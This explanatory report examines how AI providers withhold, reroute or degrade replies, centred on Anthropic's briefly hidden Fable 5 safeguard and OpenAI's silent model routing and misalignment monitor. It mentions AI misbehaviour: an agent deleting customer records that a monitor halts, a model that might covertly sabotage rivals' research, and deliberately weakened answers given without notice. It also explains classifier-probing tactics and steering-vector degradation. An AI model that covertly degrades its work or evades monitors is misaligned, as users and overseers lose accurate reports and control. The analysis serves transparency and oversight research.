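A safeguard can also cost users money without any sign that it was applied. In the Google forum post *Issue*, a user claims that Gemini 3.1 Pro responds to some unsafe prompts by adding a hidden safety instruction, and that the model then writes a polite refusal. The user complains of being charged for the instruction, the model's reasoning and the refusal, when nothing in the response shows that a filter was involved. Nobody has confirmed this account. The user proposes adding a field to the response that reports the added instruction, which would be easy to provide if the account is right.

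### Pictures that go missing

Image services can withhold part of a result by returning fewer pictures than the customer requested, as Google's Imagen has done. If a customer requested four pictures and the filter removed two, Imagen returned the other two and included a reason for the omission only if the customer had switched on that option in the request. Someone looking at the screen would probably notice the missing pictures, but a program that adds whatever it receives to a catalogue might not detect them unless its developer made it compare the number received with the number requested.

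Google's video generator Veo returns a count of the videos its filter removed, which makes missing videos easier to detect. One developer wrote in the forum post *Veo 3.1 Fast* that Google's guidelines didn't explicitly describe the charges or error codes for the various safety filters. Unclear charges matter more for video than for text because each clip is expensive to generate.

### When the recipient is a program

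A person who gets an empty reply knows that something has gone wrong, but a program may save it and carry on. If a company has Claude summarise 10,000 security reports overnight as a batch and the classifiers stop 50 of them, Anthropic's batch service marks each refused item as "succeeded", because the request went through, and puts "refusal" in the stop reason. A script that checks only for success will store those 50 items as finished summaries, some of them blank. The classifiers are most likely to stop the reports with the most detail about attacks, so anyone who later uses the summaries to count serious incidents will undercount them.

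A program can't reliably detect a vetoed reply by checking whether the reply is empty. Claude sometimes ends a turn normally without writing anything, for example after it receives the result from a tool, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives developers separate advice for that case. A vetoed reply may also contain text. If a classifier stops a streamed answer after "This update is safe to install" and before "unless you run the older version", the remaining text looks complete. The program has to read the stop reason every time. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* notes that its toolkit for building agents includes this field in both successful and failed results, so checking it only after an error isn't enough.

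Ordinary monitoring tools also miss these stops, because they usually check for error codes and a refusal from Claude returns a success code. Anthropic recommends logging each refusal and each reply from a fallback model as separate events, then raising an alert if the two counts diverge. A growing gap would mean that some refused requests never reached another model.

Reporting a veto as an error, as the Gemini API does, makes it much harder to overlook, because a program that isn't prepared for the error will normally fail visibly. The drawback is that many programs respond to any error by resending the request, which makes sense when a server is overloaded but is mostly a waste of time after a veto. Anthropic warns that repeating a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal, and recommends sending it to a different one.

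OpenAI monitors agents for misbehavior, and its *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers who receive the error "misalignment_policy_violation" to stop all further actions in the conversation, keep the records and have a person compare the agent's work with the intended task. They shouldn't retry automatically. Suppose the monitor stops an agent that is deleting customer records by mistake. If the developer's software handled the error like a refusal from Claude, by passing the job to another model, that model might finish deleting the records. Programs therefore need a stable code that identifies why the monitor acted, because providers change the wording of their explanations.

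A stop signal doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. OpenAI's monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, so the agent may have completed a harmful action before the error arrives, and the block doesn't undo it. An alert that shows the request as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered the block. OpenAI also warns that alerts aren't a complete audit history. Developers have to check their own records to find out what the agent did.

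OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically only if the developer uses one of several features that let the monitor link later requests to the same conversation. Without them, OpenAI still monitors the requests and can send alerts, but the agent keeps running. The monitor doesn't cover OpenAI's Chat Completions API.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a "cyber_policy" error can mean that OpenAI has temporarily revoked access to a model because of suspicious activity. If the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. For customers with zero data retention, the same code can also apply to a single request, and it may arrive in the middle of a stream. A developer therefore can't tell from the code alone whether a program should drop one request or stop sending requests altogether.

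OpenAI may also delay a reply to a user it considers suspicious until extra checks are complete. If the reply fails these checks, OpenAI says the stream never begins. It suggests that developers display a loading symbol in the meantime. The delay prevents users from seeing a reply cut off partway, but a program with a short time limit may give up before the checks end and record a network fault.

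The refusal signal can get lost when one model's work feeds into another's. An agent may divide a research task among subagents, and Anthropic warns that a fallback setting on the main request doesn't apply to model calls made inside a tool. If a subagent's request about malware is refused and the tool returns a blank, the main agent may write a report that omits a section without mentioning the gap. Anthropic says that in its service for running long agent sessions, a refusal ends the turn and the session goes idle. A supervising program that only waits for new output could therefore wait indefinitely.

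Software that sits between the AI service and the developer can preserve this information. UK AISI's testing tool relabels Anthropic's refusals but passes on the details, including the policy category, so a tester can tell which questions the model got wrong and which a classifier blocked. If the tool passed on only the text, both would look like wrong answers.

### What the law requires

The closest thing to a legal duty to explain a veto is in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates services that carry or store other people's content. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content for being illegal or breaking their terms. The restrictions include removing a post, making it less visible, and suspending the user's account.

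In the statement, the service must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, and disclose whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision. It must also cite the law or term of service at issue, explain how the content broke it, and tell the user how to seek redress. The duty applies only if the service has the user's electronic contact details, and it doesn't cover deceptive commercial content sent in high volumes.

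Article 17 probably doesn't cover an ordinary output veto, because it protects information "provided by" the user, such as a comment posted on a social network, and a withheld chatbot reply comes from the service. But if the user receives the reply and posts it on a social network, Article 17 applies when the network removes it, because it doesn't matter who or what originally wrote the post.

There is a better argument for applying the statement of reasons requirement to the user's side of the conversation. Chat services store prompts, uploaded files and sometimes chatbots that users have set up and shared with others. A service that deletes one of these for breaking its terms, or suspends an account because of what its owner typed, is restricting something the user provided. A week's loss of access would therefore be a stronger case for a statement of reasons than a single blocked reply.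 But a service counts as hosting only if it stores information at the user's request, and it isn't settled how far that describes a chatbot, whose main job is to generate new text.

None of the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act requires a notice for each blocked reply. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content, but not to tell them when a reply is withheld. Under Article 53, companies that supply general-purpose models must give developers who build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. That could reasonably include the fact that classifiers block certain subjects, but not a report of each blocked reply. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some significant decisions made with high-risk AI systems. A rejected job applicant could use it to ask how such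 a system contributed to the rejection, and the explanation might include a vetoed reply, but the right applies only to the decision about the applicant.

No US federal statute appears to require companies to tell users when they withhold AI replies. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that promises notice and then withholds replies silently could be violating it. Anthropic's promise that users would be informed of fallbacks could matter for this reason. The Act doesn't require companies to make such promises, and a carefully worded exception in one would limit what users could complain about.

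Some state laws come closer. A Texas law from 2021 requires large social media platforms that remove a user's content to notify the user, explain why and allow an appeal. Like Article 17, it concerns what users post, and it covers platforms whose main purpose is to let users communicate with one another. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent a challenge to the law back to the lower courts.

Under China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly take measures such as halting its generation or removing it. The provider must also correct the problem, for example by further training the model, and report to the authorities. It must have a channel for complaints and publish how it handles them and how long that takes. Users can therefore complain about a reply that disappeared, but the rules don't require the provider to give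 a reason each time.

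## Withholding without notice: the reasons for it and its costs

The law rarely requires a notice for each veto, so companies mostly decide for themselves whether to give one. In June 2026 Anthropic decided not to give notice for one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, but reversed that decision within two days, after researchers and developers protested.

### From launch to reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Page 13 of its 319-page system card described a safeguard for requests aimed at frontier LLM development (building the most advanced large language models), such as requests about pretraining pipelines (software for the first and longest stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design. In the original wording, which Willison quotes, Fable would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and users wouldn't see that anything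 had changed.

Anthropic said it was worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the terms alone wouldn't stop people willing to break them.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could see a much higher share of their own requests get weakened answers: about 30% if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or about 3% if they sent 1%.

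The protests began within hours, Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). On Wednesday Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, but the restriction remained. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) that a spokesperson defended the restriction partly on national security grounds, saying that Claude shouldn't help adversaries optimise their own chips.

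Anthropic had promised to announce when Fable switched requests to Opus. It hid only the safeguard on frontier AI work, which kept the same model and made its answers worse. Researchers knew about that safeguard because Anthropic had described it in the system card. Some press coverage confused the two. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation didn't disclose this.

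### How to make a model's answers worse

Anthropic named three methods as examples. The simplest is prompt modification. The service changes the user's request before the model receives it, perhaps by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. This is easy to set up, but a user might get the model to repeat the added text.

A steering vector leaves no text to repeat. It is a list of numbers that the service adds to the model's activations while the model writes:

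h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the steering vector and α for its strength. A developer can find v by averaging the activations for each of two sets of texts, such as expert and superficial answers, and subtracting one average from the other. Adding the result pushes the model towards one kind of answer.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights alone. In one common form, the developer trains two thin tables of numbers, B and A, whose product slightly corrects a layer's weights W:

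W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 layer has about 16.8 million weights. If the add-on's two tables are each eight numbers wide, they contain about 66,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Because the add-on is so small, the service can turn it on for a flagged request and off for the next one.

A company that wants to hide its safeguard has to weaken the model enough to make its answers less useful, but not so much that they are obviously broken. Doing so is harder than these formulas suggest. Anthropic says early prototypes of its safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which it recorded as apparent distress in the model and tracked as a possible welfare concern. The launched version caused no measured increase in apparent distress.

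### The case for secrecy

Anthropic explained its reasoning in a post for developers, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

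If a rival lab wants Fable's help with a training pipeline and the safeguard is visible, the lab can send its request, see the notice, change the wording and try again. Each attempt takes little effort and clearly shows whether the request was blocked. After a few thousand attempts, the lab could train its own imitation of the classifier and test new wordings on that, where Anthropic can't see them.

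A company that expects attackers to use feedback to lower their scores has to leave a margin. If they can bring a forbidden request's score down from 0.9 to 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 no longer catches it, so the company might lower the threshold to 0.6. If 0.03% of harmless requests score above 0.8 and 0.3% score above 0.6 (these numbers are invented), the company now stops ten times as many harmless requests, mostly from people who have never tried to fool the classifier.

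If the service weakens answers silently, the lab has to judge from their quality whether it has triggered the safeguard. Suppose Fable normally solves 80% of the lab's tasks and the weakened version solves 60%. The lab can learn almost nothing from one answer, because both versions often succeed and sometimes fail. To tell reliably whether one wording gets worse answers than another, the lab would need about 80 attempts with each.

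Honest users could also benefit from a narrow hidden safeguard. A student asking how to train a small model would probably get Fable's best answer, while a broad visible safeguard might pass the same question to Opus. According to Goldman, when Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. At launch, the alternatives to the hidden safeguard were a broader one or a delay for everybody.

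### How well the case holds up

Secrecy makes probing more expensive, but perhaps not enough to stop the people Anthropic had in mind. If each attempt cost $5, the 160 attempts in the example would cost $800. A lab that trains frontier models can easily afford that, while a student who wants to know whether a disappointing answer was deliberate probably can't.

Answers that take a long time to check are far more expensive to test. Advice about pretraining, for example, may look sensible and turn out to be bad only after weeks of training on thousands of chips. Secrecy would work best against a rival in such cases, but it would also do the most harm to an honest researcher who triggered the safeguard by mistake, because both would struggle to tell that the advice was bad.

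Anthropic also told rivals what to look for when it described the safeguard publicly. A careful lab could have asked Fable only for pieces of code that looked ordinary, or checked Fable's advice against another model's. Keeping the safeguard secret would have protected it better, but the scandal would have been much worse if anyone had discovered it.

Anthropic was already notifying users of fallbacks in cybersecurity and biology, where successful probing could help someone attack a hospital or build a weapon. It evidently thought that a robust enough classifier could still work even there when users could see it trigger. The risk of probing is therefore a reason to hide a safeguard while the company makes it robust, but little reason to hide it permanently.

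Companies can make probing harder in other ways. They can look for hundreds of slightly different versions of one forbidden request, and Anthropic keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days partly for this purpose. They can also charge for refusals and close accounts. None of these measures fully solves the problem, because a determined attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts.

If making the safeguard visible means ten times as many false positives, secrecy is better for users only when a hidden false positive is less than ten times as bad as a visible one. That is probably true for a casual question, since the user loses a little quality either way. For code that a team will build on for months, a hidden false positive seems more than ten times as bad, because a user who gets a notice can go elsewhere the same day.

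### What the critics objected to

Some critics opposed the restriction itself, while others, such as Nathan Lambert, mainly opposed the secrecy. Lambert builds open models and recently led work at the research institute AI2. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even if they frustrated users, but asked why AI research didn't have a visible classifier as well.

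Anthropic said that robust classifiers take time. But it replaced the hidden safeguard within days, so the lack of a finished classifier can't have made an alternative impossible. The replacement may have been broader or easier to evade.

Lambert also called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned". "Misaligned" usually describes a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, but here the developer intended the bad answers. However, in the same system card, Anthropic lists the danger that its models might undermine research at other AI developers. A rival who kept getting subtly bad advice from Fable couldn't have told whether the cause was the safeguard, a misaligned model or an ordinary mistake. Hiding the safeguard would therefore have made real sabotage by a model harder to recognise.

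Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. The safeguard served Anthropic's commercial interests, but it could also have had a sincere safety purpose. The company had written about the danger of speeding up other developers in its February risk report. Secrecy made it much harder to tell which motive mattered more. With visible fallbacks, outsiders can at least collect examples and see whether the classifier stops only frontier-scale training or any work that might compete with Anthropic.

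Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He proposed that the leading lab agree not to use its top model for such work, while everyone else could. That would reduce the imbalance of power, but it would slow the frontier only until a rival overtook the leading lab. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limits would hold back AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research. Anthropic said it was narrowly targeting frontier LLM development, so such projects should have been unaffected if the classifier worked as intended. While the safeguard was hidden, neither side could have used examples to settle whether it affected them.

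Making the safeguard visible addressed Lambert's main complaint but not Howard's. Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully repair the trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

### Working from a weakened answer

People build on the answers they get. Suppose a university group rents 100 GPUs, the chips used for training, for 30 days at $2 an hour each, a total of $144,000. If code from a weakened answer makes the job take 10% longer, they pay another $14,400. They will probably blame their data or their own inexperience, and they may reuse the code in the next project. They also pay Fable's price for the answer, about twice that of Opus.

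The suspicion spreads well beyond the people whose answers the service weakens. Suppose it weakens 1% of answers about machine learning, that weakened answers fail half the time, and that ordinary answers fail 10% of the time. The chance that a failed answer was a weakened one is:

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 4.8%

About 19 out of 20 failures would have nothing to do with the safeguard, but the user couldn't tell which ones, so they could suspect sabotage in any failure.

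Within days of the launch, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*, the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Fable was filtering its work on running models on GPUs, and other researchers suspected Anthropic of quietly restricting their accounts. The claims may have been right, or visible filters and ordinary errors may explain them. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% couldn't reassure many people, since only Anthropic could check it.

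### Scores for the wrong system

A benchmark score is useful only if the tester knows which system produced it. Understanding AI reports that critics feared the secret restrictions would prevent academics from benchmarking Fable. Lambert noted that, with the visible safeguards, the public wouldn't necessarily get the performance shown in Anthropic's published scores.

When a fallback is visible, a tester can at least report it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, and that in 20.9% of the attempts a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Readers can therefore see that part of Fable's score belongs to Opus. Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Anthropic also notes in its summary table that Fable's scores include the fallback.

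No tester could label hidden weakening like this. Suppose it affected 4% of a benchmark's tasks and cut the success rate on those from 85% to 45%. The overall score would fall by 1.6 percentage points, the same as the gap between Fable and Opus on Terminal-Bench. The tester would report that the two models were about equally good, and the logs would contain no evidence against this.

Even Anthropic's own figures are in some doubt. One of its benchmarks, FrontierSWE, consists of 17 very long engineering problems, including designing new training optimisers. According to the system card's changelog, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard, but the changelog lists no new benchmark runs. Fable's FrontierSWE score may therefore come from a configuration that no customer can use today. Fable still ranked first, so the effect, if any, can't have been enormous.

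### Mistakes that nobody reports

A user who doesn't know about a veto can't appeal it. After a visible fallback, a researcher can at least send the company the time of the request and the name of the model that answered. After silent weakening, the records still list Fable as the model that answered, and the only evidence is an answer that seems worse than it should be. The company could reasonably reply that models sometimes give bad answers.

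The company also loses the corrections that users would have sent. In the earlier example, a monitor makes 5,000 wrong vetoes a day. If the company announces them and users report 2%, it gets 100 corrections a day. If the vetoes are silent, it gets almost none, and any complaint that does arrive will look like one of the many ordinary complaints about poor answers.

Even a hundred reports can show where the mistakes cluster. If 30 of them come from people who study soil bacteria, the company knows which part of its policy to rewrite. The reports aren't a representative sample, since experts and angry people are more likely to send them, and a few will come from attackers who claim to be innocent. Staff can address both problems by checking the reported exchanges before changing anything.

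Reviewing a random sample of vetoes, as described earlier, gives a fairer estimate of how many are wrong. But reviewers see only the text of an exchange and may not realise that an odd question about toxins is routine in a hospital laboratory. Users can supply that context if they know a reply was withheld.

The "What is protein?" case shows how much a visible mistake can help. The user could see the switch to Opus, and such an absurd example is easy to publicise. If the service had silently weakened the reply instead, the user would have received a slightly dull paragraph about amino acids and probably not suspected anything.

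### Dropping, swapping and weakening

A service that gives no notice can drop a reply, swap in another model's answer, or weaken the answer. Users can detect some of these more easily than others.

| Silent action | What the user gets | How to detect it | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Nothing, or a result with a gap | Compare the output with the request | Blaming a technical fault |
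| Swap | A complete answer from another model | Check the model's name in the logs | Crediting or blaming the wrong model |
| Weaken | A worse answer from the named model | Run many tests with known answers | Acting on bad work |

Dropping the reply is the least deceptive way to withhold it without notice, at least when a person is reading. The user loses the answer but doesn't act on a bad one, and can ask elsewhere. Dropping the reply also gives an attacker almost as much information as a notice would.

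If a service swaps models and the user discovers that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, they can look up how well Opus does on similar tasks. They can't do this when the service weakens a model's answers instead, because the resulting system has no public track record. Anthropic's summary of benchmark results covers Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but not Fable with its answers deliberately weakened.

Weakening hides a safeguard best, which also makes it the hardest to justify. A silent swap is less harmful but can still cause a lot of anger, as OpenAI had already found twice.

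### ChatGPT in September 2025

In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers complained that the service was switching them to other models mid-conversation. Many had chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they liked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router, which could send a message on a sensitive or emotional topic to a better-suited model. The switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

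The complaints were therefore right that OpenAI was switching models without announcing each switch. The Decoder pointed out that a switch became obvious only if the user asked about it. It also noted that OpenAI had first presented the system as a response to "acute distress", a much narrower category than emotional topics. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* added that users couldn't turn the router off.

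A notice that appears only on request is weak, because people have to suspect a switch before they ask. In the forum post *Complaints about secretly switching models*, one user claimed that the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" while GPT-5 was answering. If this single account is accurate, the display was worse than no notice, because it gave users a reason not to ask.

The probing argument is much weaker here than for Fable. Most people who tell a chatbot about a bad day aren't trying to learn what triggers a classifier, although some may want to avoid the stricter model. Silence could also be kinder, since someone in distress might feel judged by a message saying the service had found them too emotional for their usual model. But the service could show which model is answering without explaining what triggered the switch.

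As far as Turley's description shows, the router usually acted before GPT-4o had written anything, so these switches are borderline cases of a veto.

### Codex in February 2026

OpenAI's coding tool Codex provides better evidence because its logs record which model answered. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber using GPT-5.3-Codex reported that the tool suddenly became slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on the logs and found an entry from 12 February that listed GPT-5.2 as the model behind a completed response. The entry shows that a different model answered, but it does not show why.

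The likely cause is the rerouting described earlier, which OpenAI applied to accounts its systems had flagged for suspicious cybersecurity activity. A reply quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* promised notifications in every version of Codex and a link to Trusted Access, where users could verify their identity and get the model back. Some of the flags reportedly came from a bug that OpenAI then fixed.

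OpenAI swapped models silently for a while, but it had planned to tell users and released the safeguard before the notice was ready. That is more excusable than Anthropic's deliberate secrecy, though it made little difference to a programmer who spent the afternoon looking for a fault in their own set-up. Waiting a few days for the notice would have avoided the problem, but it would have left the stronger model open to suspected attackers for those days. OpenAI could also have blocked the flagged accounts with an error, as it said it would do for developers using its API.

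According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post for Codex users, people who suspected rerouting could send a trivial test command, read the model's name in the returned data, and report a false positive from inside the tool. The test worked because OpenAI was flagging whole accounts, so even a harmless command went to the other model. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. That would be fairer to someone with one suspicious request, but a harmless test would then go to the normal model and wouldn't show whether the suspicious request had been rerouted. Users would have to check the log entry for that request or rely on the notice.

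### What happens on Reddit when moderators explain

Social media platforms have removed posts for much longer than AI services have withheld replies, and researchers have measured the effects of explaining those removals. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which suggests that an automatic notice can be useful.

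A survey from the same year by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, asked 907 Reddit users about a post that moderators had just removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it happened. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

Neither study was an experiment. Moderators chose which removals to explain, and they may have made more effort for people who seemed likely to improve. Communities that explain their decisions may also have clearer rules. The explanations themselves could therefore have less effect than the figures indicate.

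The finding on fairness probably applies reasonably well to AI services, because people resent unexplained decisions in both settings. The finding that later removals drop is harder to apply. On Reddit, fewer removals usually mean that users have learned the rules, which is what moderators want. If users of an AI service trigger fewer vetoes after reading an explanation, some may have learned to ask for permitted things and others to disguise forbidden ones. A company would have to read samples of the later requests to find out. Where most vetoes are mistakes, an explanation may mainly teach harmless users to avoid certain words.

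Reddit also used to ban accounts secretly. The owner of a "shadowbanned" account could keep posting, but nobody else saw the posts. The reason resembled Anthropic's, since a spammer who notices a ban opens another account. In 2015 Reddit introduced visible suspensions for ordinary users who broke the rules, and kept shadowbans for spam. That division works fairly well because spam accounts tend to behave very differently from people. It would be much harder to apply to frontier AI work, where a rival lab's request for help with training code can look exactly like one from a university.

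## Who may lift, overrule or appeal a veto

A monitor that judges only the text of an exchange will always make some mistakes. Correcting them takes someone who knows more about the person asking or has the authority to change the monitor. Users have very little of that authority, businesses that build on a model have somewhat more, and the developer's staff have most of it. But in June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule those staff.

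### What a user can do about one wrong veto

A user can rephrase the question or try another model, but neither lifts the veto. Users can sometimes lift a veto themselves, as with some of the chats that OpenAI pauses because its agent may have misunderstood the task. But a service can't reasonably let users do this when the veto blocks a request for malware.

In most other cases the user has to ask the company. OpenAI's support team takes reports about single blocks. In April 2026 Anthropic offered exemptions to remedy wrong cybersecurity blocks. People whose legitimate work had been blocked could apply to its Cyber Verification Program through an online form, *Cyber Use Case*. This is a lot to ask of someone who has lost one reply. A student with a homework question about software flaws doesn't need standing permission to test exploits, and she probably wouldn't get it.

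Members of the programme have since gained a narrower route. One member posted Anthropic's approval letter, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), online. In it, Anthropic tells members who suspect a false positive to check that they are using the approved account and that their work is within the programme's limits, and then to report the block on a form. Anthropic promises to review "the specific block" and use the feedback to refine its safeguards, but it doesn't promise a deadline or an answer. By the time anyone reviews the block, the member will probably have asked another model, so the review mainly helps people who would have hit the same mistake later.

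Anthropic also has an appeal form for people who think it wrongly banned their account, which is a much bigger loss than one reply.

People who report missed attacks get more attention than people who report wrong vetoes. In June, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit ways of getting past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for such reports day and night. The difference is reasonable because a missed attack can do far more damage than a wrong veto, but it means the company will learn about missed attacks faster than about wrong vetoes.

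### What the business running the app can change

A business can usually add vetoes without asking permission. On Amazon Bedrock it can write its own rules, and Google lets it adjust the filters for everyday categories such as harassment. Microsoft lets customers choose how severe content must be before most of its filters act, but they must apply to switch the filters off.

The model developer's safeguards are harder to remove. A company that builds a homework app on Claude can block violent stories that Anthropic would allow, but it can't unlock help with hacking. This lets the developer keep a minimum standard in every app without writing rules for each one. The user may have to deal with two companies, since either could have vetoed the reply and only one can reverse it.

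A business that obtains an exemption also decides which employees get it. Under Anthropic's programme, an administrator assigns the exemption to a role or to a workspace, which is a separate area of the company's account. Smaller businesses on the Team plan can't limit it to particular employees, so an exemption approved for two security engineers also covers everyone else on the account.

### One model with several sets of vetoes

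Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer vetoes. At launch, Anthropic gave it, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to the partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version that kept the cybersecurity safeguards but removed the biology and chemistry ones.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program, which had offered weaker safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, all three tiers of the new programme include Mythos 5.1, so people can no longer tell from the model's name which vetoes apply. A freelance researcher and a team that tests power grids can both use Mythos 5.1, but the researcher will be blocked much more often.

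| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

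Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges, with five attempts at each. Each challenge involved planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation. Without an exemption, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the success rate without any safeguards as 67.6%, so the Red Team safeguards did not measurably reduce the model's success rate on these tasks.

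Defense Access isn't meant for attacks, so the 46 stops are mostly what Anthropic wanted. The four successes show that someone who stole a defender's account could occasionally use it to attack. But the test didn't measure how often the safeguards interrupt a defender who is analysing malware, which most applicants will want to know. The Red Team result is also less precise than it looks. Even if the attempts were independent, zero stops in 50 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and five attempts at the same challenge aren't independent.

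The best evidence for the benefits comes from Glasswing. Anthropic says its partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. It considers this an undercount because only some partners answered its survey. The figure doesn't show how many of these the partners would have found with the normal safeguards in place, or how many they have fixed. Still, Fable's safeguards often interrupt the search for vulnerabilities, so the exemption probably accounts for a good part of the result.

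### Getting an exemption and keeping it

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks individual applicants for government photo identification and possibly a live selfie. They need a paid plan and can apply only for Defense Access. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs professional evidence, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can offer a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. In-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

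These checks are sensible, but they favour people with a track record. A gifted newcomer can't get Red Team Access alone, and a new firm may have to wait a year. A criminal with a registered company and two certified employees would have a better chance than an honest student.

Anthropic also limits what members can do with an exemption. By default, it covers only work on their own systems and independent research into vulnerabilities. A firm that wants to use it for clients needs a second approval, usually for a service in which its own staff run the model and clients see only the finished work. Without this rule, a firm with 25 approved users could sell thousands of unapproved customers a chatbot with most cybersecurity vetoes lifted. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

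In the Claude Console, where developers manage their use of the API, every administrator counts towards the organisation's seat limit. If the organisation exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose the exemption until the number of users is back within the limit. Adding one user too many could therefore interrupt the whole team's work, perhaps during an attack.

Some vetoes remain in every tier, including those on extortion, mass destruction of data, and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. The exemption applies only to cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved penetration tester will meet the same biology vetoes as anyone else. Anthropic also warns that members may still have permitted work wrongly blocked.

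Anthropic's staff decide on the two lower tiers themselves. They can narrow or withdraw an exemption at their "sole discretion" if they see activity that breaks the company's policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. The terms mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI started Trusted Access with a lighter check, the identity verification it offered to rerouted Codex users. An identity check is quick and lets the company ban a person instead of an email address, but it reveals little about the person's plans. Anthropic's Red Team checks reveal more but involve a two-week wait.

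A business needs Microsoft's approval to turn off the ordinary filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It may have good reason to want them off, for example if it analyses violent threats for the police. Microsoft approves the business, not each person who uses the app. This is simpler for users, who don't have to prove their identity, but Microsoft has to trust the business to control them.

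### The directive of 12 June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and that a US official told Bloomberg the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

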